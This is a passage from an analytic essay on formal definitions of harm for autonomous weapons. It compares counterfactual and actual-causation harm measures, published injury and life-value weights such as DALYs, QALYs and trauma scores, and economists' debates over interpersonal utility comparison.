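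A designer who took this advice could count what happens to people directly, for example by minimising expected deaths regardless of who causes them. Holding fire in the crossing example would then score 1.5. This approach is easy to program and avoids every puzzle above. But it would count a bystander killed by the weapon the same as a townsperson killed by the fighters, and for many people that difference is the reason to talk about harm at all.

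Johansson and Risberg reply that the failure of the existing accounts doesn't show that harm is a jumble. If moral judgement distorts our verdicts about harm, they think that should encourage theorists, who can then dismiss some of the awkward verdicts as unreliable. They propose that an event harms a person when it adversely affects her well-being. This gives the right answer about the tear gas and may well be true, but they don't analyse "adversely affects", and they suspect that causal facts settle some cases and counterfactual facts others. The proposal would therefore be little help to a programmer, who needs a definition of that phrase.

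### A default action and a penalty for harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, put the comparative account into a causal model, a set of equations that record how some variables affect others. They replace the vague "had it not occurred" with a default action, *ā*, which the user must name. Suppose the agent does *a* and the outcome is *y*, and let *U* measure how good an outcome is for the person. Slightly simplified, the harm is

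*h*(*a*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*y*′) − *U*(*y*))

The sum runs over the outcomes *y*′ that the default action might have produced, and *P*(*y*′ | *a*, *y*) is the probability that it would have produced *y*′, given what actually happened. The harm is how much better off the person would have been under the default, averaged over the outcomes the default might have produced. Outcomes that would have left her worse off count as zero harm and go into a matching measure of benefit. Averaging this harm over the possible outcomes *y* gives the expected harm before the agent acts. The expected benefit minus the expected harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default.

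That last fact explains why an agent that simply maximises expected utility is indifferent to harm: it will accept one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty and maximise

expected utility − *λ* × expected harm

where *λ* is the agent's aversion to harm. At *λ* = 0 the penalty disappears. At *λ* = 2, a unit of harm needs more than three units of benefit to justify it. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with no drug as the default, they found a dose that cut expected harm by 90% compared with the most effective dose while giving up only 2% of the effect.

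They also proved a result that applies to the scoring methods proposed for weapons. It covers any objective that scores only actions, circumstances and outcomes, and ignores what would have happened under the default. Under mild conditions, for any such objective, the way actions lead to outcomes can change so that maximising the score can select a needlessly harmful action, meaning that another action would be at least as good for the person and less harmful. Harm here is again measured against the chosen default. Retraining on the new conditions does not remove the problem. The theorem shows only that such a change exists, so a designer would still need evidence about how likely it is.

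### Actual causation and a default level of well-being

Beckers and colleagues use a default too, but theirs is a level of well-being, *d*, which need not be the result of any particular action. In their definition, doing *x* harms a person if the outcome *o* meets two conditions:

1. *u*(*o*) < *d*. The person ends up below the default level.
2. There is an alternative *x*′ and an outcome *o*′ such that doing *x* rather than *x*′ caused *o* rather than *o*′, and *u*(*o*) < *u*(*o*′). The action caused this outcome instead of a better one.

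The quantitative version, from *Quantifying Harm* (2022), also by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, sets the amount of harm at

max(0, min(*d*, *u*(*o*′)) − *u*(*o*))

using whichever alternative gives the largest figure. Suppose full health is worth 1, life with a permanent injury 0.9 and death 0, and that the default is full health. If a strike kills someone whom every alternative would have left injured, the harm is 0.9, because no available action could have given her more.

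Under the usual test, an action causes an outcome if the outcome would have been different without the action. Halpern's definition of actual causation also allows the modeller to hold some other facts fixed as they actually were. In the drone case, the rebels never attacked, because the refugees were already dead. If the modeller holds the absence of an attack fixed and removes the bombing, the refugees live. So the bombing caused their deaths, and if the default is being alive, it harmed them. Batman's keeping the golf clubs also caused Robin to go without them, but it did not harm him. Robin had no reason to expect clubs, so the default is a life without them, and he has not fallen below it. If Batman had given him a set every season, the default would be higher, and keeping the clubs would harm him.

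Richens and colleagues argue that too much counts as harm under this notion of causing. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning and his officer has a duty to rescue him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer tries, and another will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier. If we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire and imagine a rescue, the soldier survives, so by this definition the officer harmed him. That answer is doubtful because the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, yet it comes from the same step that gave the right answer about the drone.

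Their own method handles pre-emption by letting the user leave out some causal routes. In the drone case, the direct harm ignores that the bombing forestalled the rebels, so it includes every refugee. The total harm takes the rebels into account and is zero. They think both figures are legitimate and that the right one depends on the question. A thief who takes one dollar, and thereby stops another thief from taking two, seems to harm the victim. Someone who shoots a captive to spare him death by torture arguably does not harm him, although the two cases have the same causal equations. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the routes case by case lets a modeller tailor the result. This is a fair worry for a weapon, because the developer might prefer the smaller figure.

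The two teams also disagree about whether the actual-causation definition is practical. In the worst case, the time needed to decide whether an action harms someone under this definition is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. The definition's designers expect real models to be small enough for this not to matter. Richens and colleagues reply that the definition can't handle even their drug model, which has a continuous range of doses.

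### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Both teams worked through the same medical example. A disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom then die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment 80% survive, but according to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically favour Treatment 1. Assume that three independent traits determine each patient's outcome: whether she would survive untreated, whether Treatment 1 works on her, and whether she is allergic to Treatment 2.

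Richens and colleagues use "no treatment" as the default. By this standard, Treatment 1 harms nobody, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died without it. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients, and half of those would have survived untreated, so it harms 10% of patients (0.2 × 0.5).

Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default level and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 would have saved four in five of the 20% who die after Treatment 1, so Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients (0.2 × 0.8). The remaining 4% would have died under any option, and Treatment 1 did not cause their deaths because it did not interfere with the disease. Treatment 2 harms all of the 20% who die after it because it kills them itself, including those whom the disease would have killed later.

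To show where the difference comes from, the table below splits it into two steps. The fourth column keeps the usual test of causation but compares each option with all the others, and the last column adds actual causation.

| Option | Patients who die | Harmed, compared with no treatment | Harmed, compared with any alternative | Harmed, with actual causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0% | 46% | 46% |
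| Treatment 1 | 20% | 0% | 16% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 20% | 10% | 16% | 20% |

Widening the comparison makes the two treatments equally harmful, because each would have saved four in five of the patients who die after receiving the other. Taking actual causation into account makes them unequal again, and the whole gap between 16% and 20% consists of patients who would have died under every option but whom Treatment 2 happened to kill first. Treatment 1 is therefore less harmful on both accounts, but for different reasons.

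Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, and would count as doing better than one who uses Treatment 2. This objection is strong against minimising harm alone, but weaker against the rule Richens and colleagues propose, which also counts recoveries. Under that rule, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1*λ* and no treatment scores 0.5, so Treatment 2 is preferred when *λ* is below 3.

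Richens and colleagues object to comparing each patient's outcome with the best option for that patient, because nobody can know in advance who is allergic to a drug, and doctors usually describe a drug that works less well for some people as less beneficial for them rather than harmful. Someone assessing a weapon would also have to choose whether to judge it against the best action in hindsight or against a fixed standard.

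All these percentages also depend on the assumption that the traits are independent. If every patient with the allergy would have survived untreated, Treatment 2 harms 20% of patients compared with no treatment. If none of them would have, it harms nobody. An ordinary trial would show the same survival rates in both cases, because no patient both takes the drug and goes without it. Without a full causal model, Richens and colleagues can put an upper limit on the harm but cannot calculate it exactly.

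Researchers in precision medicine, which fits treatments to individual patients, have since disagreed over the question. According to Beckers and colleagues, Mueller and Pearl want doctors to give extra weight to the chance of harming a patient, while Dawid and Senn, later joined by Sarvet and Stensrud, defend the standard practice of relying on average effects, which amounts to setting *λ* at zero.

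### The crossing example under four defaults

To apply both definitions to the crossing example, suppose again that a permanent injury counts as a tenth of a death, and that the people at risk from the strikes are not among the townspeople the fighters might kill. The expected harm of each option is then:

| Option | Default action: hold fire | Default action: strike now | Default level: alive and unhurt | Default level: alive with a permanent injury |
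|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: strike now | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B: strike at the bridge | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| C: smaller charge | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D: hold fire | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.35 |
| Lowest score | D | A | C | C |

Measuring harm against a default action always gives the default a score of zero, because no outcome can be worse than itself. A weapon that minimised only this kind of harm could therefore always justify taking the default. If the default were holding fire, the weapon could justify holding fire whatever its sensors detected. Richens and colleagues deny that a zero score makes the default harmless in any deeper sense, since the default is only a point of comparison, but this distinction would not affect a program that minimises the score.

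The full rule depends less on the default. If the default is holding fire, the rule uses the smaller charge when *λ* is below 1.5 and holds fire when it is above. If the default is striking now, the rule uses the smaller charge until *λ* reaches about 0.67, and then strikes now. A designer with a mild aversion to harm would therefore get the same action from either default, and at *λ* = 0 the default makes no difference.

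With a default level, every option can do harm. If the level is being alive and unhurt, the harm from holding fire is an expected 1.5 deaths, because any of the other options would have saved the townspeople. If the level is lowered to life with a permanent injury, the six injuries in option C no longer count as harm, and each death counts for slightly less. The weapon picks C under both levels in this example, but under the higher one the choice still depends on how many injuries equal a death.

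Pre-emption can also change the measured harm. Suppose the bystander in option A is one of the five townspeople whom the fighters may kill. With holding fire as the default, the expected harm of killing him drops from 1 to 0.7, because he had a 30% chance of dying anyway. A weapon using this measure would give less protection to civilians who were already in danger. A measure based on actual causation would still count a full death.

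### Forced organ donation

Beckers and colleagues use a well-known kind of case to show the advantage of minimising harm over maximising utility. Billy, who is healthy, is walking past a hospital where five patients will die without transplants. Killing him for his organs would save all five, and maximising expected utility seems to recommend doing so. But they argue that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, taking the organs harms Billy, while leaving him alone harms no one.

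Most people want the answer to be that leaving Billy alone harms no one, but the definition gives that answer only if "current state of health" is read in a particular way. The five patients are alive now. If their default is staying alive, then dying leaves them worse off than the default, and an available alternative would have saved them. Both conditions of the definition are met, so leaving Billy alone harms five people. To get zero harm, the default for the patients has to include dying of their illnesses, while the default for Billy is a healthy life. In the medical example, Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured because effective treatments were available. Billy's organs would be an effective treatment too. The cases differ because the patients have no claim to his organs, and that judgement has to be built into the default before harm is calculated.

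The rule with a penalty also needs a moral judgement, this time about the size of *λ*. With doing nothing as the default, killing Billy brings a net gain of four lives and a harm of one, so the rule forbids killing him only if *λ* is above 4. A value chosen for drug doses or weapons might be far too low to protect him. Beckers and colleagues also suggest an extra penalty for harm that falls disproportionately on a small group, which could be Billy alone.

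Under either definition, the default level alone does not determine whether an action harms someone. If no available action could have prevented a death, even a high default does not make that death a harm unless the action itself caused it. The 4% of patients who could not have been saved therefore stay out of Treatment 1's total, however high the default is. But when the options lead to different outcomes for different people, as in the hospital and at the crossing, the default can reverse the result. In the expanded 2026 text of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues replace the single level with a range. An outcome below the range is a harm, one above it is a benefit, and one within it is neither. Small shortfalls then need not all count as harms, but someone has to choose two numbers instead of one.

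Neither team offers a general method for choosing a default. Beckers and colleagues regard this flexibility as a strength, because people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a dying patient by ending her life can express their disagreement as one about the default. That works well for analysing a dispute after the event, but a weapon must have a default before it acts. Setting the townspeople's default at safety, or at whatever the fighters would do to them, means deciding whether they are entitled to the weapon's protection.

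## Putting deaths, injuries and damage on one scale

A weapon cannot compare one death with six injuries until somebody gives it a list of the harms that count and a weight for each. The weight of a permanent injury, *w*, is the fraction of a death it counts as. The designers of the weapon algorithms mostly left these weights for experts or annotators to supply. But health agencies and transport departments have published similar weights for decades, and a programmer could copy them. The agencies produced them for disease statistics, hospital budgets and road safety, and their figures differ enough to change what the weapon does at the crossing.

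### The harms on the law's list

Treaty law sets no exchange rate between deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but armed forces can end up using one anyway. *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (Vestner, 2024) reports that the standard American method of estimating collateral damage gives the commander one figure for civilians who may be injured or killed before a planned strike is carried out. A program that used this figure as its measure of harm would count an injury the same as a death, which sets *w* at 1, and option C in the crossing example would score 6. Vestner also describes a weighting model by Zurek and colleagues that separates death, injury and damage to objects, so it can weight them differently.

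That model counts mental as well as physical injury, but lawyers disagree about whether mental injury should count. Winter, in *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, observes that another article of Additional Protocol I mentions "health" separately from injury, and that the treaty bans acts meant mainly to spread terror among civilians. Both suggest that the drafters had more than wounds in mind. But they were writing in the 1970s, when mental health received much less attention, and states have some reason to leave out suffering that nobody can trace to a wound or easily forecast. The *Tallinn Manual* excludes stress and fear. Winter would include every kind of harm by default, because leaving some out distorts the total. This seems right in principle, and disease statistics already include depression and anxiety disorders. But mental harm is harder to predict, since a program can estimate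 how many people are inside a blast radius much better than how many survivors will still have nightmares in five years.

The Protocol also gives special protection to some objects, including places of worship, cultural property, the natural environment, things that civilians need to survive, and sites such as dams that would release dangerous forces. A designer could ban attacks on these objects, as the ethical governor did with the cemetery, or give damage to them a very large weight. Both approaches protect an object until sparing it would cause enough harm to exceed that weight, and then only the ban does.

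### Power, water and hospital care

A strike on an electricity substation may hurt nobody that day but still stop the water pumps and, once the hospital's generator runs out of fuel, kill patients on ventilators. Lawyers call these later harms reverberating effects. The ICRC holds that an attacker must count reasonably foreseeable ones, since the treaty covers all incidental harm that an attack "may be expected" to cause.

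Many states take a narrower view of harm. Winter calls their position perverse, because the same states count the military advantage of an attack as a whole, and some look to the success of the overall operation. A practical argument for the narrow view is that each later effect depends on what other people do, such as how fast engineers repair the line or who gets the remaining fuel, so the estimates become less reliable with every step. But a program that counts only deaths from the blast sets later deaths at zero, which is probably a worse estimate than a rough guess when the target is a substation that supplies a hospital.

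A designer who includes such effects has to decide how far ahead to look and avoid counting a loss twice. If the value placed on the substation already reflects the people who depend on it, adding their deaths counts the same harm again.

These effects can change the result at the crossing. Suppose the bridge in option B carries the power line to the town's hospital, and the strike will cut the line, causing an expected 0.3 deaths. This raises option B's score from 0.8 to 1.1, so striking now, which scores 1, does less harm. If the injuries from the smaller charge are bad enough to rule out option C as well (*w* above about 0.17), the weapon strikes now and kills the bystander to avoid cutting the power line.

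### Disability-adjusted life years

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures lost health in years. It has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

A death counts as the number of years a person of that age could still expect to live, according to a standard life table. An injury counts as the number of years someone lives with it, multiplied by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (death). The most widely used weights come from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose *Global Burden of Disease Study 2021 (GBD 2021) Disability Weights* cover 440 health states.

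Researchers obtain the weights mainly from surveys. They describe two people with different health problems and ask respondents which is healthier. The more respondents agree, the further apart the two states are on the scale. Researchers also ask respondents to compare programmes that prevent deaths with programmes that prevent illness, and use the answers to set how far each state is from death.

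Local surveys can give local weights. *Disability weight measurement for the severity of different diseases in Wuhan, China* estimates the weight for the long-term loss of an arm without treatment at 0.133, with a range from 0.05 to 0.255. Someone who loses an arm at 30 and lives for another 50 years loses 6.65 DALYs (0.133 × 50), while someone who dies at 30 with the same prospects loses 50. The ratio of the first loss to the second is 0.133, so the disability weight of a permanent injury can serve directly as *w* when both people have the same number of years ahead.

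The weight for a temporary injury can't be read as a fraction of a death, because it applies only while the injury lasts. The same survey gives a short-term concussion a weight of 0.048. If the concussion lasts a month, the victim loses 0.004 years of healthy life, or about a day and a half. A careless programmer might instead count it as a twentieth of a death.

DALYs were designed to compare the burden of diseases between countries and over time. WHO's *Global Health Estimates 2021* (2024), for example, gives DALYs by cause, age, sex and region for 2000 to 2021. A health ministry can use these totals to compare the burden of road injuries with that of malaria in its population. Errors in the weight for one injury matter little in such comparisons, because the differences between countries come mostly from how many people are ill, but at the crossing the weight determines the outcome.

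### Quality-adjusted life years

Quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) count health gained instead of health lost. A year in full health is worth 1 QALY and death is worth 0, so the scale runs opposite to disability weights. Health services use QALYs to compare treatments. If one drug gives patients two extra years at a quality of 0.5 and another gives them one extra year in full health, each yields one QALY, and the cheaper drug is better value.

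One way to measure the quality of a health state is to ask people what risk of death they would accept to escape it. The forum post *Disability Weights* gives the example of an operation that would restore full health without lengthening life, but has a 20% chance of killing the patient. A person who would be equally happy to have the operation or not values life in their present state at 0.8 of life in full health, and so values the loss of health at 0.2 of a death. Another way is to ask people how many years of life they would give up to be healthy.

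This makes the threshold in the crossing example concrete, where option C does less harm than option B only if *w* is below about 0.13. The smaller charge is the better choice if its victims would refuse a cure with a 13% risk of killing them. If they would accept that risk, the weapon should wait for the bridge.

Researchers in each country usually set QALY weights by asking a sample of the public to value the states described by a standard questionnaire, most often the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Some states come out below zero, meaning respondents thought them worse than being dead. The values long used in Britain put the worst state at −0.594, so an injury that left a healthy person permanently in that state would have a *w* of about 1.6. A weapon using this scale would kill a civilian rather than injure one so badly. This cannot happen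 with disability weights, which stop at 1.

### Trauma scores

Doctors and crash investigators use scales that are quicker to apply. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable), mainly by its threat to life. Hospitals often combine the grades into an Injury Severity Score by squaring the worst grade in each of the three most badly injured body regions and adding the squares. The score helps hospitals predict who will survive and compare their results for similar patients.

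The grades are ranks, so a grade 4 injury is worse than a grade 2 injury but not necessarily twice as bad. A programmer who divided the grade by six would value a serious injury, grade 3, at half a death. The US Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, uses a much lower figure. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026) converts the grades into these fractions of a life:

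| Grade of the worst injury | Fraction of a life |
|---|---|
| 1: minor | 0.003 |
| 2: moderate | 0.047 |
| 3: serious | 0.105 |
| 4: severe | 0.266 |
| 5: critical | 0.593 |
| 6: fatal | 1 |

Winter asks how a programmer should compare one life with a dozen serious injuries. Under these fractions, a dozen serious injuries count as 1.26 deaths and a dozen moderate ones as 0.56.

The same six fractions already appeared in guidance from the US Department of Transportation (2011), which cites a study of the QALYs that injured people lose as their basis. But all injuries with the same trauma grade get the same weight, even though the grade reflects danger to life more than lasting disability. Standard illustrations of the scale put an amputated arm at grade 3 and a ruptured spleen at grade 4. Most people who have a ruptured spleen removed in time go on to live fairly normal lives, yet the table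 counts that injury as two and a half times as bad as the lost arm. Such errors partly cancel out when a regulator adds up thousands of crashes, but they may not when a weapon chooses between two strikes.

FMCSA also has to estimate how severe injuries were, because police reports sort casualties into a few broad classes, such as "incapacitating" and "possible injury". The agency uses a statistical table to convert these into trauma grades. A weapon would have a harder task, because it would have to grade injuries before they happened, while the officers who wrote the reports had at least seen the casualties.

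### The value of a statistical life

Money can put a damaged building and a death on one scale, which none of these health scales can do, and transport regulators already put a monetary value on preventing a death. The value of a statistical life is the amount people will collectively pay to prevent one expected death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 risk of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current American figure, for analyses with 2025 as their base year. The figure was $9.1 million for 2012 and has risen with prices and real incomes. Economists estimate such values largely from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs and from what people spend on safer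 products.

When a weapon compares only deaths and injuries, the dollar value of a life doesn't affect the result, because a serious injury counts as 0.105 of a life whether a life is worth $9.1 million or $14.2 million. The dollar value matters when the comparison also includes damage. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost work, property damage and traffic delays to the value of the lives, and estimates the cost of a crash involving a large truck at about $15.2 million if it is fatal and $49,000 if nobody is hurt.

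Suppose a weapon used this method and option B would also destroy the bridge. If replacing the bridge cost more than $2.84 million (a fifth of $14.2 million), option B would score above 1, and killing the bystander would count as less harmful than striking at the bridge. Some readers will take this as proof that the method is wrong. A defender could answer that people in a poor town may also die for lack of a bridge, but the program should then count those deaths directly.

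Winter argues that a weapon's designers could put precise numbers on life, since governments already do so with the value of a statistical life. People, including lawyers, ethicists and officers, would choose the numbers calmly before the war, and states could publish them or agree to give civilian harm extra weight. Vestner reports the opposing view that human dignity forbids defining the worth of a person's life and suffering mathematically, but also notes that military software already calculates some forms of incidental harm.

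The precedent is weaker than Winter suggests. A road regulator uses the figure to decide how much to spend on reducing small risks to unidentified people, who generally share both the cost and the benefit. The bystander at the crossing faces certain death and gets nothing in return. The amount that people will pay to avoid a tiny risk is poor evidence of how bad it is to kill one of them. It is better evidence of how injuries compare with deaths, since the values for both come from the same kind of choice.

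### Age and disability

Life-year scales treat a child's death as worse than an old person's because they count the years each could still have lived. If a five-year-old could expect 80 more years and a 78-year-old 10, the child's death adds eight times as many DALYs. The early version of the DALY also gave extra weight to years of young adulthood, but the researchers dropped this weighting in 2010. FMCSA applies the same value of a statistical life to every death.

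Many people agree that a child's death is the greater loss, since the old person has already had the years that the child will miss. The objection is that the old person's ten remaining years are all she has, and that a machine that counts her death as an eighth of a child's will repeatedly direct danger to streets where old people live. A much smaller difference caused a public outcry when the US Environmental Protection Agency tried valuing people over 70 at 37% less than others in an analysis of air pollution, and the outcry led the agency to abandon the practice in 2003. The treaty wording on proportionality refers to civilian life without mentioning age.

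QALYs also count saving a disabled person's life as a smaller benefit. If life with a spinal injury has a quality of 0.6, saving someone with that injury for ten years yields 6 QALYs, while saving someone in full health for the same period yields 10. Disability groups object that this makes disabled people's lives worth less, and since 2010 American law has barred Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, from using such a measure as a threshold for coverage. DALYs avoid part of this problem because the years lost through a death don't depend on the health of the person who died.

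Disability groups also object that healthy respondents overestimate how bad a disability is for people who have lived with it for years. The evidence is mixed, since weights calculated from injured patients' answers can also be higher than the standard ones. Lowering the weight of a lost leg to reflect how well people can live without one would also make a weapon more likely to select attacks that cause such injuries. A designer can give every death the full weight, whatever the victim's health, and still treat the loss of a leg as a grave harm to someone who had two.

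### Published weights at the crossing

The table assumes that all six people injured in option C have the same injury and that everyone at risk has the same number of years left to live. The figure for the lost arm comes from the Wuhan survey, and the other figures come from FMCSA.

| Injury to each person | *w* | Score of option C (6*w*) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.047 | 0.28 | C |
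| Serious | 0.105 | 0.63 | C |
| Loss of an arm, untreated | 0.133 | 0.798 | C |
| Severe | 0.266 | 1.60 | B |
| Critical | 0.593 | 3.56 | B |

If the injury is a lost arm, option C scores 0.002 better than the bridge. But the survey's values for that injury range from 0.05 to 0.255, which would put option C anywhere between 0.3 and 1.53, so they are too imprecise to determine which option the weapon should choose.

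The predicted injury matters as much as the weight. Suppose the weapon predicts serious injuries, with some chance that each will be severe. The expected weight passes 0.13 once that chance exceeds about 18%. The weapon would use the smaller charge if it estimated the chance at 15%, but at 20% it would wait for the bridge, despite the 10% chance of killing eight people.

Age can outweigh both. Measured in DALYs, *w* is the disability weight multiplied by the years the injured person will live with the injury, divided by the years of life a death would take away. Suppose the smaller charge would take an arm from each of six people with 15 years left to live, and the people at the bridge are children with 75. The six injuries then count as only 0.16 of a child's death, which clearly favors option C. If the ages are reversed, so that the children would lose their arms and the people at the bridge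 have 15 years left, the six injuries count as four deaths, and the weapon would wait to strike at the bridge.

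## Comparing one person's harm with another's

In published injury weights, losing an arm counts as the same fraction of a death for everyone. But the injury may end a violinist's career and not a singer's, and two people may dread it to different degrees. A weapon that adds up harms has to put all these losses on one scale. Economists have argued since the 1930s about whether any observation could justify such a scale.

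### Robbins's objection

The British economist Lionel Robbins raised the problem while attacking a popular argument for taxing the rich. The argument was that people value an extra pound less the more they have, so moving a pound from a rich man to a poor one increases total satisfaction. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science*, Robbins (1932) objected that the premise describes how one person values his own income, while the conclusion compares two people's satisfaction.

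Robbins contrasted two kinds of disagreement. If observers disagree about whether A prefers one good to another, they can ask A, or offer him both and see which he takes. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 a year than B gets from £2,000, asking them may not settle it, because A and B may each claim to get more and neither can look into the other's mind. Robbins wrote that testing their bloodstreams would not test their satisfaction either.

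Robbins knew that people compare each other's satisfaction every day, but he thought these comparisons relied on convention. People in Western democracies assume that equal incomes give equal satisfaction to people in similar circumstances. If someone from another civilisation insisted that members of his caste felt ten times as much satisfaction as others, Robbins thought "we could not refute him", even if we found the claim hateful.

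Robbins wanted to keep the convention, and he firmly believed that modern societies built on any other assumption were unstable. He objected only to presenting a value judgement as a scientific finding. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) said that his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod had very slender practical implications. That may be true of taxes, where legislators can adopt the convention openly, but in a weapon the convention is a number in a program, which is easier to mistake for a measurement.

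### What a person's choices reveal

A person's choices between gambles can show how strongly they prefer one thing to another. Some surveys, for example, ask what risk of death people would accept to escape an illness. Economists use such choices to build a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome the person might face. John Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, explains that comparisons of the differences between these numbers have a clear meaning because they correspond to choices the person would make.

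Q's choices do not determine the zero point or the unit of the utility scale, much as the same temperature can be written as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit. If *U* describes Q's choices, so does *aU* + *b*, for any positive *a* and any *b*. Harsanyi (1955) pointed out in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* that two people who would accept exactly the same gambles could therefore still differ in how much they have at stake.

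Changing the scale used to measure one person's welfare can reverse the choice made by a least-harm rule. Suppose option X reduces P's welfare by 4 units and Q's by 1, while option Y reduces each person's welfare by 2. A rule that minimizes total harm picks Y, because the total is 4 rather than 5. If Q's units are multiplied by three, the totals become 7 for X and 8 for Y, and the rule picks X.

| Option | Harm to P | Harm to Q | Total | Total with Q's scale multiplied by four |
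|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 1 | 5 | 4 + 4 = 8 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 + 8 = 10 |

Y does less harm on the original figures, but X does less once the multiplier passes 2. Nothing Q does could show which version is right, because Y harms Q twice as much as X does in both, and Q would accept the same gambles. More data about P and Q would not help either, because even with a complete record of every gamble each of them would accept, one could still defend the weapon's choice of either X or Y.

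### Arrow's theorem and Sen's results

The American economist Kenneth Arrow shared Robbins's doubts, and wrote in 1951 that interpersonal comparison of utilities "has no meaning". He asked whether a rule could rank options for a group using only each person's own ranking, and set five conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of personal rankings.
- It ranks all the options, without going round in circles.
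- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the rule.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No one person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least two people and three options. His rules use only each person's ranking of the options, which doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. The Indian economist Amartya Sen proved that adding strength of preference doesn't remove the impossibility if different people's strengths remain non-comparable. Under the fourth condition, the rule can compare two options using only each person's figures for those two. Without a common scale, harms of 1 and 2 contain the same information as harms of 10 and 500, because multiplying by 490 and subtracting 480 turns the first pair into the second. The figures therefore show only which option is worse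 for that person, which the ranking already showed.

Comparisons between people do remove the impossibility. In his Nobel lecture, Sen (1999) reports that even knowing who is worse off than whom, without knowing by how much, is enough. Different rules need different comparisons, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines formally. Translated into harms, they are:

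| Rule | What it has to compare between people |
|---|---|
| Harm the fewest people | Whether each person falls below a set level |
| Protect the worst-off person | Levels: who ends up worse off |
| Minimise total harm | Units: who loses more, and by how much |
| Minimise total harm, with extra weight for the badly off | Levels, units and the zero point |

Counting heads makes the smallest demands, because it ignores how severe each harm is.

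Adding up losses requires units of welfare that are comparable between people, but not comparable levels, while protecting the worst-off person requires the reverse. Suppose P and Q both start with a welfare of 10. Option X leaves P at 6 and Q at 9, and option Y leaves both at 8, so a rule that protects the worst-off person picks Y. Q's choices are also consistent with a scale that is 5 points lower throughout. On that scale, X leaves P at 6 and Q at 4, and Y leaves P at 8 and Q at 3, so the same rule picks X. The total harm is still 5 under X and 4 under Y, so a rule that adds up losses picks Y on either scale.

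None of this determines which rule a designer should adopt. Roberts (2006) adds that even when both levels and differences of welfare can be compared between people, the feasible rules cannot take account of a range of questions about how welfare is distributed.

### Imagining oneself in another's place

Harsanyi thought people could compare welfare by imagining themselves in each other's places. In the 1955 paper he asked how people would rank social situations if they had an equal chance of ending up in the place of anyone involved. They would take on that person's attitudes and tastes as well as circumstances, so an atheist considering a believer's loss of a shrine would have to imagine it as the believer. If they chose rationally under risk, they would pick the situation with the highest average welfare.

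In the example with P and Q, he would expect a harm of 2.5 from X and 2 from Y, and would choose Y. But if Q's scale is multiplied by four, he would expect 4 from X and 5 from Y, and would choose X. The thought experiment gives a reason to average the figures once they are comparable, but it does not make them comparable.

Harsanyi's candidate was psychology. He supposed that a list of personal characteristics *R*, produced by a person's genes, education and experience, explains all the differences between people's utility functions. The welfare of person *i* with resources *Aᵢ* is then

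*V*(*Aᵢ*, *Rᵢ*)

where *V* is the same function for everyone. Nobody knows what *V* looks like, and Harsanyi accepted that we have to use our own imperfect estimates of it. He expected significant errors, particularly about people whose culture and social background are very different from ours. He replied that a judgement can be mistaken without being meaningless.

Harsanyi also answered Robbins's caste example in the 1955 paper. He argued that if two people show no observable difference, there is no evidence for assuming that one of them feels more. Deductive logic allows the assumption, but inductive logic, the logic of drawing conclusions from evidence, does not. Harsanyi thought the argument was somewhat weaker when the two people differ in some observable way, such as their sex, but he still considered the assumption gratuitous.

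This seems right as a reply to the man from the caste, who has offered no evidence. It is a more troubling basis for a weapon's rule, because new evidence could overturn an equality that is only the best guess without it. Suppose a survey found that people who had lived through years of war reported less distress after an injury. If the rule were based on felt welfare, that finding would be a reason to direct danger towards them. Sen objects to relying on mental states for a related reason. People in lasting poverty or subjection may adjust their desires and take pleasure in small achievements, though they remain deprived.

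Another doubt about the imagined lottery is that attitudes to risk may be a poor guide to what people think is fair. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006), a questionnaire experiment, asked people to rank both risky payoffs and income distributions. Their answers followed systematically different principles in the two cases, whatever their cultural background. *Interpersonal Comparison of Welfare Based on Harsanyi's Equiprobability Model* notes that the model also assumes all observers share the same extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person in one situation and being another person in another. If they don't, two teams of designers could carry out the exercise honestly and still program their weapons differently.

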